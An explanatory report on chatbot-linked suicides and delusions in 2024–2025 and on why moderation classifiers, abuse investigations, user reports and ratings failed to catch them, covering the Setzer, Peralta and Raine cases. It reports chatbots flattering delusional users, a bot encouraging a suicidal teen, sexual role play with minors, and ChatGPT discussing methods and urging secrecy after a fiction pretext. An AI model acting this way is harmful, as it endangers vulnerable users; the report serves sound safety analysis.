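# Chatbot-reinforced delusions and suicides, 2024 to 2025, and why monitoring missed them

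## How chatbot companies monitored conversations in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025, families, doctors and journalists reported a series of suicides, psychiatric breakdowns and at least one killing that followed long conversations with AI chatbots. The best-known cases involved ChatGPT and Character.AI. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is a general-purpose assistant that had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them built by other users. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Clinicians still disagree about how much the chatbots contributed, compared with everything else in these people's lives.

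"AI psychosis" is a press term, not a diagnosis, for delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) notes that the available accounts mention hallucinations far less often than delusions. A "delusional spiral" is a long exchange in which the user and chatbot strengthen a false belief. The user offers an idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the next reply builds on it. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user regardless of the truth, keeps the exchange going.

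These conversations ran on the companies' own computers, so a written record existed before anyone came to harm. Staff could learn from that record that a user was in trouble only through a few channels, most of which the companies had built for other purposes.

### Moderation classifiers

A moderation classifier is a program that scores a single message or image for the probability that it falls into a listed category. OpenAI released its current classifier in September 2024. Outside developers can use it for free, and ChatGPT uses an internal version. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the classifier gives each text or image a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag. Ten of the categories cover harassment, hate, illicit advice, sexual content and violence. The other three cover self-harm: content that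 promotes or depicts it, content in which the speaker states an intention to do it, and content that encourages it or gives instructions. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes a score as the probability that the content violates the relevant policy. The classifier therefore treats a suicidal message as a type of problem content, on the same list as pornography and advice on shoplifting.

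The accuracy of OpenAI's classifier varies by category. OpenAI measures it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which approaches 1 as a classifier finds more of the true cases with fewer false alarms. The classifier scored 0.826 for stated intent to self-harm and 0.673 for self-harm instructions, compared with 0.950 for sexual content. OpenAI ran these tests on samples of public data, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the classifier works on private conversations that go on for months.

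No category covers delusion, mania or emotional dependence. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The company conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger and reinforce the idea by showing curiosity. The message would not fit any of the 13 descriptions either. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a paper by psychiatrists and AI researchers, argues that filters of this kind catch overt harm, such as frank talk of suicide, but are relatively insensitive to a belief that grows a little with every exchange.

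A flag has no effect unless the company attaches a consequence to it. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists the consequences it uses in ChatGPT: a warning to the user, a blocked reply, a bar on sharing the conversation and, very rarely, a ban. All of these apply to the person who wrote the message. Character.AI took a similar approach. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes a pop-up that directs the user to a crisis line when the system detects keywords related to suicide or self-harm.

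In its 2024 transparency report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, OpenAI described an automated system that tracked each account's history of policy violations, sent warnings and could lead to the user losing the account. Adding up scores and flags across all of one person's conversations, known as account-level aggregation, was therefore familiar technology. Applied to self-harm scores, it could have shown a user getting worse over weeks. This matters in cases like that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose messages drew hundreds of flags, according to his parents' complaint.

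### Abuse monitoring and human review

Abuse monitoring means searching for users who break the rules to harm others or the company. Investigators start with a kind of misuse and look for accounts that fit it. OpenAI wrote in the same 2024 report that it had assigned investigators to "specific categories of potential harm", and gave the example of people using ChatGPT to defraud or scam others. The categories a company chooses largely determine what its investigators find.

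Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation. They reported that the company's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material, but that nobody was yet checking conversations for signs that a user was in distress or thinking of self-harm. OpenAI had begun to look for talk of suicide and self-harm by the time the article came out in November 2025.

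The team's published work fits that account. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes ten cases: six covert influence campaigns, two hacking operations, a job-application fraud and a task scam. One case, which the investigators named "Sneer Review", shows how thorough they could be. They linked a group of accounts writing mostly in Chinese to comments on TikTok and X, counted 220 comments generated against a single Pakistani activist, and found that the same users had drafted an internal performance review of the propaganda operation in ChatGPT. They then banned the accounts. In another case, from the Philippines, none of the comments they found online had drawn more than single-digit likes or replies.

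OpenAI employed people who could follow a user's behaviour across many conversations and work out what was going on. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking at patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions", which is roughly what spotting a delusional spiral would take. But a person losing touch with reality in a private chat would be harder to find than a propaganda campaign, because they would be one among hundreds of millions of users and would leave none of the public posts that let an investigator trace a campaign back to a cluster of accounts.

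The search for child exploitation material went furthest, because its findings were reported outside the company. OpenAI scanned every image and video that users uploaded, and a human moderator checked what the scan flagged. OpenAI reported illegal material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. It sent the center 75,027 reports between January and June 2025, though several reports can concern the same user.

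In human review, a staff member reads a flagged conversation and decides what to do. In August 2025 OpenAI explained that when it detected users planning to harm others, a small team read their conversations and could ban the users or refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. For suicidal users, OpenAI said the chatbot itself would respond with empathy and direct them to a crisis line. The privacy argument against involving the police is serious, because a police visit can make a crisis worse and users who fear one may stop confiding in the chatbot. It is a weaker argument against human review, because staff already read private conversations when they suspected fraud or violence.

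### User reports

A user, or someone close to the user, can also tell the company directly. OpenAI's web form, *Report Content*, asks for "potential policy violations or illegal content". OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that automated systems and trained staff compare each report with the law and the terms of use, and close it without further action if they find no violation. A mother's report that her son has stopped sleeping and believes ChatGPT is alive would not describe a violation, so it could be closed this way.

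Even reports that fitted the form could go unanswered. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes a test it ran in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, got ChatGPT to produce harmful material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and reported the 20 worst replies one at a time. Two weeks later they had received one answer, which did not identify the report it concerned. The test used only one account. It also counted only answers, so OpenAI may have acted on some of the reports without telling the researchers.

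Other people wrote to customer support. Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, did so repeatedly and described his own psychological harm, but Fortune (2025) reported that support staff did not understand how serious his situation was.

In March 2025, a warning reached OpenAI's leaders outside official channels. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and others received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails brought the behaviour to the company's attention. The emails they describe express more wonder than complaint, and probably would not have fit any category on a form for reporting violations.

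### Approval ratings and usage statistics

The last channel, approval ratings, carried the most data and had the least to do with safety. These ratings are users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down on replies, or preferences that the company infers from whether users come back. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses for them. Before a release, staff give a new version of the model to a small share of users and compare ratings and usage patterns in aggregate. Ratings can also serve as a reward in training, which teaches the model to produce replies people like. In both cases, staff use the ratings to make decisions about the product and don't look at individual users. The risk of relying on ratings became public in April 2025, when OpenAI released a flattering version that test users had liked.

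By these measures, a man in a delusional spiral who enjoys spending many hours a day with a chatbot that calls him a genius looks like a satisfied and loyal customer. OpenAI had some reason to doubt that heavy use was a good sign. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users in late 2024 and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and lonely or unwell people may simply talk to chatbots more, but it was still reason to examine hours of use as a possible signal (anything in the messages, the replies or the usage record that pointed to danger beforehand). A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that the product is useful.

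### The user who abuses and the user who is harmed

Most of this monitoring rests on the assumption that the danger comes from a bad user trying to misuse a neutral tool. In May 2025, OpenAI likewise described the pre-release safety evaluations that could block a launch as "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", although it also tested answers to questions about suicide and health.

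In the 2024 and 2025 cases, the user was usually the person harmed, and the chatbot's replies contributed to the harm. Monitoring therefore had to cover the replies as well as the user's messages. A fraudster's own messages reveal his intentions, but in a delusional spiral the user may write nothing worse than an odd theory about mathematics. The alarming part is the chatbot's repeated assurance that the theory is correct. OpenAI's classifier does score replies as well as prompts, but none of its categories covers praise for a false theory.

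Remedies for misuse are also poorly suited to users in crisis. A ban stops a scammer from using the tool, but it leaves a suicidal teenager as suicidal as before, with the conversation ended and nobody informed. He needs another person to find out, which seldom happened through the channels of the period. The two kinds of case can overlap, because a deluded user may threaten other people, and the rules on violence then apply to someone who is ill.

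### Complaints, transcripts, journalism and company statements

Much of the public information about individual cases comes from lawsuits. A complaint's quotations from chat logs are fairly reliable, because the other side can check them against the full record, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote, and they choose them to win. Claims about what a company knew or intended remain allegations until a court has tested them.

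Transcripts are the best evidence of what user and chatbot wrote. The largest collection of harmful cases, described in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), contains 391,562 messages from 19 users. Many participants came from a support group, all of them volunteered or had relatives who did, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample can show how a spiral develops but not how common spirals are. Journalists had separately confirmed the real-life events described in some participants' logs. A user's copy of a chat does not include the company's scores or flags, or show whether anyone at the company looked at the conversation.

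Journalism is often the only outside source for that side. Some employees spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, so readers cannot weigh each person's motives. But the reporters' finding about the investigators does not depend on any one witness, and OpenAI's own threat reports are consistent with it.

Company statements need the most careful reading. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes a warning from Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, that AI companies will be more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. A company's page about its safeguards is reasonable evidence that a system existed, but poor evidence that it worked in a given case. Admissions are more credible because a company has little to gain from inventing them. In August 2025, the month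 Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer and that its classifier had sometimes underestimated the severity of content.

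## Sewell Setzer, Juliana Peralta and Character.AI

Two teenagers who confided in Character.AI's bots died by suicide sixteen weeks apart, Juliana Peralta in November 2023 and Sewell Setzer in February 2024. The public learned of Sewell's death first. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in October 2024, and Juliana's parents sued in September 2025. Both suits were settled, so the families' claims about the company remain allegations, though journalists have read Juliana's chats.

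### Juliana Peralta

Juliana, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, downloaded Character.AI in August 2023. According to The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), Apple's App Store then rated the app for ages 12 and up, so she did not need a parent's approval. She talked most with Hero, a bot modelled on a character in the video game Omori, and used the name Kintoru, which became "Kin" in the bots' replies. She died on 8 November, about a week before a therapy appointment her mother had made for her.

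Reporters from the Post and 60 Minutes each read about 300 pages of her conversations with Hero. The early ones are about friends and difficult classes. Later, she told Hero 55 times that she was feeling suicidal, according to CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025). In their complaint, her parents say she did so "almost daily". Fifty-five times in under three months is about four times a week, and the rate was probably higher near the end, since the first weeks were mostly about school and friends. In October she told Hero that she was going to write her suicide letter.

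Hero told her to stop and assured her that they would work through it together. The bot also suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt and encouraged her to see the therapist. Her parents allege that it still kept drawing her back to the app. Christine Yu Moutier, a psychiatrist and chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told the Post that in such cases the software seems to put empathy and a special relationship ahead of keeping the person alive. A classifier looking for replies that encourage self-harm would have found little in these exchanges, because the signs of danger were in Juliana's own messages and in how often she sent them.

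Juliana's account held other signals. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), a state lawsuit that draws on her parents' complaint, describes sexual conversations between Juliana, who was 13, and bots called Kaeya and Cyno. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, counted 10 to 20 bots that had sexual conversations with her and said Juliana started none of those conversations. The parents also allege that she lost sleep because the bots messaged her whenever she stopped replying, as IBTimes UK's *'You're Mine to Do Whatever I Want'* reports, and that she withdrew from friends and family. Character.AI had the time of every message, though it could not see her withdrawal directly.

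### Sewell Setzer

Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, when he was 14, according to his mother's complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024). Most of his conversations were with bots named after characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. By May or June he was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had left the school basketball team. His school cited him six times for lateness and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. Late in the year he started using his snack money to pay $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who saw him five times diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder and advised him to spend less time on social media, but did not know he used Character.AI.

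Garcia alleges that Sewell mentioned his age in his chats and that several bots still engaged him in sexual role play. After he spoke of suicide, the Daenerys bot repeatedly raised the subject. It asked whether he had a plan, and when he expressed doubts, it said that was no reason not to go through with it. Unlike Hero's pep talks, these messages contained obvious warning signs that a program scoring the bot's side of the conversation could have detected.

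Character.AI let users rewrite a bot's replies and marked the rewritten ones "edited." Some replies in Sewell's chats carry that mark, and Garcia's lawyers could not recover the originals, which may have been milder or worse. The lawyers believed that the screenshots in the complaint were unedited except where marked, but only the company could have confirmed this.

He also used at least two usernames and several personas. Once, after borrowing his mother's computer for schoolwork, he used it to open a new email address and a new Character.AI account. Monitoring that combined activity by account would therefore have started over with the new one unless the company could tell that both accounts belonged to the same boy.

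On 23 February 2024, after trouble at school, Setzer's parents took away his phone. He tried to reach the app on his mother's Kindle and then on her work computer. On 28 February he found the phone, logged on and told the Daenerys bot that he was coming home to her. The bot urged him to come, and he died moments later. In her complaint, Garcia attributes his feeling that he could not go on to losing access to the app. A New York family makes a similar claim about their daughter, called "Nina" in court papers, who survived a suicide attempt after her mother blocked the app. Two families' accounts cannot show how common this is, but they are a reason for caution about any remedy that only cuts off a distressed child's access.

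Garcia blames the bots for her son's depression. The timing fits her account, but it would also fit a boy who was already becoming unwell and turned to the app for comfort. No court weighed the two explanations against each other. The signals mattered in either case, because a company can notice a crisis whether or not it caused it.

### Role play as a problem for classifiers

Moderation classifiers mostly assess the literal wording of a single message, but Character.AI users often write as somebody else. Sewell wrote as Aegon and Daenero, and Juliana as Kin. A teenager writing a tragic scene can type the same sentence as one who means to die. In December 2024 Dominic Perella, then interim chief executive, told Axios (*Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*, 2024) that the company was in entertainment and that its models had to be "fun to talk to". Interrupting the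 story whenever it turned dark would conflict with that aim.

Fictional role-play can hide real danger as well as resemble it. Sewell's last message, that he was coming home, would score close to zero on any self-harm scale. It was alarming only to a reader who knew that he had spoken of suicide and longed to join the character. "Shifting", an idea from online forums that a person can move their consciousness from this reality to a preferred one, is also alarming only in context and matches no item on a standard list of harmful content. Both teenagers wrote "I will shift" repeatedly in their journals, and Juliana discussed the idea with Hero.

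False positives would have been a serious problem too. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users by 2025. When Futurism searched the site in October 2024, it found many bots explicitly devoted to suicide themes. A keyword filter would presumably have flagged messages throughout conversations with them.

Role play is a much weaker excuse in Juliana's case. She told Hero about her classes and about being left out by her friends, which are the troubles of a real eighth-grader rather than part of a video game's plot. She also told the same bot 55 times that she felt suicidal, which is hard to explain as one scene in a story. A system that counted such statements across weeks and gave extra weight to details of ordinary life would have had a good chance of distinguishing her from someone writing sad stories. These two cases cannot show how many other users it would have flagged by mistake,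 because both came to light through a death.

Character.AI could also have matched its response to how certain it was that a user was at risk. It could have shown a crisis-line number even on weak evidence, because someone writing fiction could dismiss the message with one click. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google had shown such messages for years to people who searched for or posted about suicide. Contacting a parent or sending a moderator into a private chat would have required stronger evidence, which repeated mentions of suicide could have provided.

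Researchers have had some success with a different task, finding dangerous characters. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* describes a model that identified the less safe ones with an F1-score of 0.81. The F1-score combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The model could help a company remove the worst bots, but it rates characters, not users, and an affectionate, cheerful bot like Hero might pass.

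### Filters and moderators in 2023 and 2024

Character.AI's terms of service had forbidden the glorification or promotion of self-harm and suicide since at least October 2023, the month before Juliana died. By early 2024 the company also stated on its website that it did not allow pornography or the sexual exploitation of minors, and promised that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". These rules restricted content, and a child who wrote that she wanted to die would not break them, because she would not be glorifying or promoting suicide. Garcia alleges that the company was not enforcing its guidelines while Sewell used the app. If her screenshots are authentic and unedited, the filters failed even on sexual content, which the rules covered.

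Character.AI had no self-harm pop-up until around October 2024, roughly two years after launch, a company spokesperson confirmed to The Washington Post. That was eleven months after Juliana's death and almost eight after Sewell's. The company announced the pop-up on 22 October, the date stamped by the court on Garcia's complaint. In December 2025, 60 Minutes reporters told a bot that they wanted to die. A link to mental health resources appeared, but they could close it and keep chatting for as long as they liked while still expressing distress.

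The best evidence about human review is a job advertisement for the company's "first-ever full-time T&S hire". (Trust and safety staff write and enforce the rules on content and conduct.) A job board dates the advertisement, *Head of Trust & Safety*, to 9 February 2024, three months after Juliana's death and 19 days before Sewell's. The new head would manage an existing team of external moderators, improve their tools and "build out an escalation flow", meaning a route by which a problem reaches someone who can deal with it. So Character.AI already had moderators, but was still looking for someone to organise the response when they found a serious case. The advertisement also asked for the escalation flow to focus on "user satisfaction", which sounds more like handling complaints than emergencies. It does not specify what the moderators were reading.

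In December 2024, with two lawsuits pending, Character.AI posted two advertisements for more moderators. Harrison Dupré, in *Embattled Character.AI Hiring Trust and Safety Staff*, reported that these contractors would check flagged content against the company's standards, remove what broke them and answer users' questions about safety. A spokesperson denied that the lawsuits had prompted the hiring and said that the company already had a "robust" trust and safety team. Neither advertisement mentions checking on the person who wrote the flagged content.

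No public evidence shows that anyone at Character.AI read Juliana's or Sewell's chats while they were alive, or that a flag on either account led to human review. It is also unclear whether the company scored their messages for self-harm. In the later case of Adam Raine, the family's complaint detailed OpenAI's scores for his messages, but no such scores have been made public for Juliana's or Sewell's.

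### Why nobody reported the chats

A user report requires someone who knows about the conversation and thinks something is wrong with it. The children knew about their conversations but did not regard the bots as the problem. In his journal, Sewell listed "not being lonely" and his experiences with Daenerys among the things he was grateful for. Nina wrote that the bots had made her feel loved. Juliana still told Hero, the bot she would have had to report, how she was feeling, but her parents allege that she no longer felt able to tell her family, friends, teachers or counsellors.

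The parents did not know about their children's conversations with the chatbots, and would have objected if they had. Montoya had the family's devices charged in the hallway at night and occasionally checked the apps on her daughter's phone, but she had never heard of Character.AI. In CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide*, she recalled noticing that Juliana was quieter, moodier and on her phone a lot, which she attributed to growing up. She thought her daughter was texting friends, because the app's chats look like text messages. Garcia learned only after Sewell's death that he had been talking to several bots. Axios found that the parents of all three teenagers in the first two lawsuits had been unaware that their children used the app, and that parents had no clear way to find out unless the child mentioned it or they saw the app on the phone. In March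 2025, Character.AI added a weekly summary for parents that showed the time spent and the most-used characters but did not include what was said.

The users who built the bots might also have noticed something, but Character.AI told its users that creators could never see other people's conversations with their characters. This rule protected privacy, but it also meant that the company was the only party apart from the child that could read the chats. Juliana also left a handful of posts on Discord and TikTok, one of which appeared to refer to suicide, but her mother discovered them much later.

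Reports to Character.AI could work when the sender knew what to look for. In March 2025 Garcia's lawyers found several bots on the site that used Sewell's picture and imitated his personality, including one with a call feature in his voice. Fortune (2025) reported that they notified Character.AI, which agreed that the bots broke its terms and began removing them. Impersonation is a clear breach, and anyone can see it on a public profile. But when a private user sent a report that month, the help centre replied with an automated message promising to look into it, according to the Kentucky Attorney General.

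### Twenty-two months between a death and a lawsuit

When police arrived at Juliana's home, they found Character.AI open on her phone. Her family received the police report six months later, but the app's name meant little to Montoya, who associated it with her daughter's interest in Disney characters and anime. In 2025 she discovered Juliana's social media posts and went to the Social Media Victims Law Center, the firm that also represented Garcia. The attorney Laura Marquez-Garrett saw nothing unusual in the posts, but Juliana's notebooks stood out to her because they resembled Sewell's. A technical consultant then recovered the chats from the phone, and the parents sued that September.

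The discovery depended on one law firm seeing both journals. The shared phrase is weak evidence about the product. Juliana's parents concede in their complaint that she may have picked up "shifting" elsewhere, and Futurism quotes a Reddit user explaining it in 2019, three years before Character.AI launched. The phrase was useful because it led the lawyers to the chats, which are much better evidence.

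In the meantime, people trying to judge the product's safety did not know about Juliana's death. When Garcia sued in October 2024, her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, in *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, presented her suit as the first of its kind against the company. Reporters, doctors and regulators could discuss Sewell's death as a single event with its own causes. It would have been harder to do so had they known of an earlier death with a similar history. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1209* dates Juliana's case to 8 November 2023, but the only report it holds is the Post's article from September 2025, so a researcher who consulted the database in 2024 would have found nothing on her.

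Character.AI was better placed than any outsider because it had run both sets of conversations. But unless someone told the company that a user had died, it would see only an inactive account, like that of any teenager who had lost interest. The families knew of the deaths but did not have the chats. It took a lawsuit to combine this information, and even lawsuits do not always make the facts public. The mother in a Texas case against Character.AI, Doe (2025), told a Senate hearing that the company was "fighting to keep our lawsuit out of public view".

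After Sewell's case became known, others came forward, many of them to lawyers. Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, estimated in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026) that around 250 people had contacted her organisation since Garcia first did so in May 2024. They blamed several chatbots for harms ranging from lost sleep to suicide. These attributions are their own, and the number cannot show how common such harms are, but it is far larger than the handful of cases that reached court.

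### The company's defence, the ruling and the settlements

Character.AI expressed sympathy to both families and denied neglecting safety. It said it invested "tremendous resources" in its safety programme, had released self-harm resources and features for minors, and worked with outside experts on online safety. Most of its safety features date from after both deaths. The families also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in 2024 in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Google said that the two companies were unrelated and that it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

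The defendants asked the federal judge in Florida to dismiss Garcia's case, but the judge let it proceed in May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the court was willing to treat the app as a product. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. The court also rejected, at that stage, the defence that the First Amendment protected the bots' output as speech, and it kept Google in the case as the possible maker of a component (Winston & Strawn, 2025). A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the decision established nothing about what Character.AI's filters had caught or missed. It did bring the case closer to a trial that could have established this.

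Before any trial, Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, limit their chat time until then, and introduce checks to identify minors. Minors could still use other features, such as Stories, in which they set up scenes between characters. Ending the conversations meant that Character.AI no longer had to identify which of its millions of young role-players were in trouble. But adults kept open-ended chat, and the ban worked only if the company could tell who was a child. In early December, 60 Minutes reporters found it easy to lie about their age and reach the adult version. According to his mother, Sewell had mentioned his age in his chats, which is better evidence than a birth date typed into a form.

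On 7 January 2026 Law360 reported, under *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, that Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the app, had agreed to settle the suits over young users, including those over the two deaths. The settlements covered five cases, and their terms were confidential and included no admission of liability. They spared the families a trial, but also meant that no court would hear whether the company's software had scored Juliana's 55 statements, whether a moderator had opened either account, or what the original replies were in Sewell's edited chats.

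Kentucky's attorney general filed his own suit against Character.AI and its founders the next day. Long passages of the public version are redacted, including examples of chats and users' complaints, which suggests that the state has obtained company records the public has not seen.

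## Adam Raine and the 377 flagged messages

The most detailed public record of a chatbot company's monitoring is about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes counts of flagged messages, hours of use and the score given to one photograph. These figures are allegations, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

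### Seven months on one account

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework. He asked about geometry, chemical symbols and Spanish verbs, and in October he used it to study California's driving laws. In late autumn he wrote that he had no happiness and felt lonely, bored and anxious. In December he told ChatGPT that knowing he could end his life calmed him when his anxiety was bad.

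By March 2025 Adam was writing about suicide openly. Between 22 March and 4 April he told ChatGPT about four attempts and sent photographs of injuries from two of them. He wrote that ChatGPT was the only one who knew. In other messages he said he would die that night or was about to write his suicide note. ChatGPT usually expressed sympathy and suggested he seek help, then continued the conversation. His parents allege that from January it also discussed methods with him. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. If he had left it there, his family would probably have found it.

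According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm over these months. It gave 181 of them a score above 50% and 23 a score above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. There are more flagged messages than mentions by Adam, so the 377 may include some of ChatGPT's replies, or messages about self-harm that did not use the word "suicide", but the complaint does not specify.

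By March Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often until after two in the morning. His chats rose from a few dozen a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next, had stored that he was 16 and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". If that is right, OpenAI already had information showing that he was a minor.

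### Live scores or a later calculation

The Raines present the scores as something OpenAI had at the time. They write that its systems tracked the conversations "in real-time" and that its moderation technology analysed every message and uploaded image. If so, OpenAI had 377 warnings about Adam while he was alive. But OpenAI may have had only similar scores, or none at all, if the family's lawyers calculated these after his death.

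The evidence suggests that the counts of flagged messages were calculated after Adam's death. The lawyers already had them on the day they sued. The court stamped the original filing, Raine and Raine's *Complaint* (2025), on 26 August 2025, and Hendrix's *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) quoted the same counts from it that day. Plaintiffs normally obtain a company's internal records through discovery, the exchange of evidence after a lawsuit begins. But the family had access to the conversations because Adam's parents had searched his devices after he died, and anyone with a transcript can run it through OpenAI's moderation tool.

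The wording of the Raines' complaint supports the same conclusion. The lawyers attribute the last photograph's score to "OpenAI's Moderation API", which is the public tool, not ChatGPT's internal version. They switch to the conditional when they write that analyzing patterns across Adam's whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs. Counting how often Adam and ChatGPT each mentioned suicide takes only a text search.

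This is not proof, because OpenAI could have handed over records before the suit, and the lawyers may mean "in real-time" literally. Even if the numbers were calculated later, OpenAI may also have scored messages at the time. The company has described using classifiers in ChatGPT and admitted that they sometimes underestimated the severity of content, which makes sense only if they were running. Most likely, an internal classifier scored at least some of Adam's messages as he sent them, and the published numbers were reconstructed with a related public tool. The internal classifier may have used different thresholds, so it could have flagged more or fewer than 377 messages.

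On that reading, the numbers show that software OpenAI offered for free could find hundreds of warning signs in Adam's account, which is enough to work out what different monitoring rules would have caught. They cannot establish that anyone at OpenAI knew about him, or that a list of his flags existed in April 2025.

### What a threshold catches

The simplest rule acts on any single message whose score passes a fixed threshold. Adam used ChatGPT for about 32 weeks, so the complaint's totals translate into these averages:

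| Rule | Messages caught | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm score above 90% | 23 | fewer than 1 |
| Self-harm score above 50% | 181 | about 6 |
| Any self-harm flag | 377 | about 12 |

A company that acted only on scores above 90% would have passed over 94% of the flagged messages. It would still have caught 23, and a single one might have been enough if a trained person had read the conversation around it. But a novelist, a grieving friend or a student quoting a poem can write a sentence that scores just as high, so the score alone could not have distinguished Adam from them. Hundreds of millions of users would send a great many such messages, as OpenAI's own count of users in distress later suggested.

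The weekly count of flags on the account rose from two or three to more than 20, an increase of at least sevenfold and perhaps more than tenfold. Few novelists or students would show a rise like that while also using the chatbot until two in the morning every night.

Judging by the totals, the rise also seems to have come early. If Adam's account drew three flags every week from September through December, the top of the range given for December, it would have drawn about 50 by New Year. The other 325 or so would then fall in the 14 weeks before his death, an average of more than 22 a week. Either his account was already drawing about 20 flags a week for much of the winter, or some weeks in spring had far more than "over 20" implies. A rule set at ten flags a week would therefore probably have identified the account before the first attempt he described, on 22 March.

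Engineers often divide a count of flags by total activity so that heavy use alone does not trigger an alarm. That correction would have hidden the rise in Adam's flags. If "chats" in the complaint means messages, two or three flags a week was about 1% of what he sent at January's volume, and 20 a week was also about 1% at April's, so his talk of self-harm grew roughly in step with his overall use. The rise still mattered, even if heavier use fully explained it, because a boy who writes about killing himself 20 times a week is in more danger than one who does so twice, however much else he writes. The growth in his use was also a warning.

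### Why the last photograph scored 0%

On the morning he died, Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph of his preparations. According to the Raines, OpenAI's moderation tool scored it 0% for self-harm. As the complaint describes it, the photograph showed objects in a bedroom, with no person and no injury. It was alarming because of everything Adam had written in the months before, but the tool assessed each item separately and so could not take those messages into account.

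ChatGPT's reply told Adam that it knew what he was asking, which shows that the danger was recognisable. The chatbot produces each reply from the preceding conversation as well as the newest message. The classifier, made by the same company, lacked that context and rated the image as harmless. No system passed ChatGPT's acknowledgement of the image's meaning to a person who could help.

The complaint also states that OpenAI's image recognition correctly identified the injuries in Adam's earlier photographs. The only evidence it quotes is ChatGPT's replies, which described a visible mark or recommended first aid. It gives no moderation scores for those photographs, so they can't show whether the classifier recognised injuries better than preparations for suicide.

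Written messages are also hard to interpret on their own. After one attempt, Adam asked whether anyone would notice a mark, which someone with a shaving cut might also ask. On another occasion, when ChatGPT resisted a question about methods, he said he was building a character, and it then answered. A program scoring that message alone would have no evidence that his explanation was false. If it also had his December confession and his statements of intent, there would have been good reason for it to treat the question as real, whatever purpose he gave.

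The complaint's claim that the moderation tool detects self-harm "with up to 99.8% accuracy" is little evidence of how well it finds such messages. Accuracy is the share of all items that a classifier gets right, and most messages have nothing to do with self-harm. If one message in a thousand does, a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. OpenAI's precision-recall figures are more useful, though they also measure only how well the tool scores separate items.

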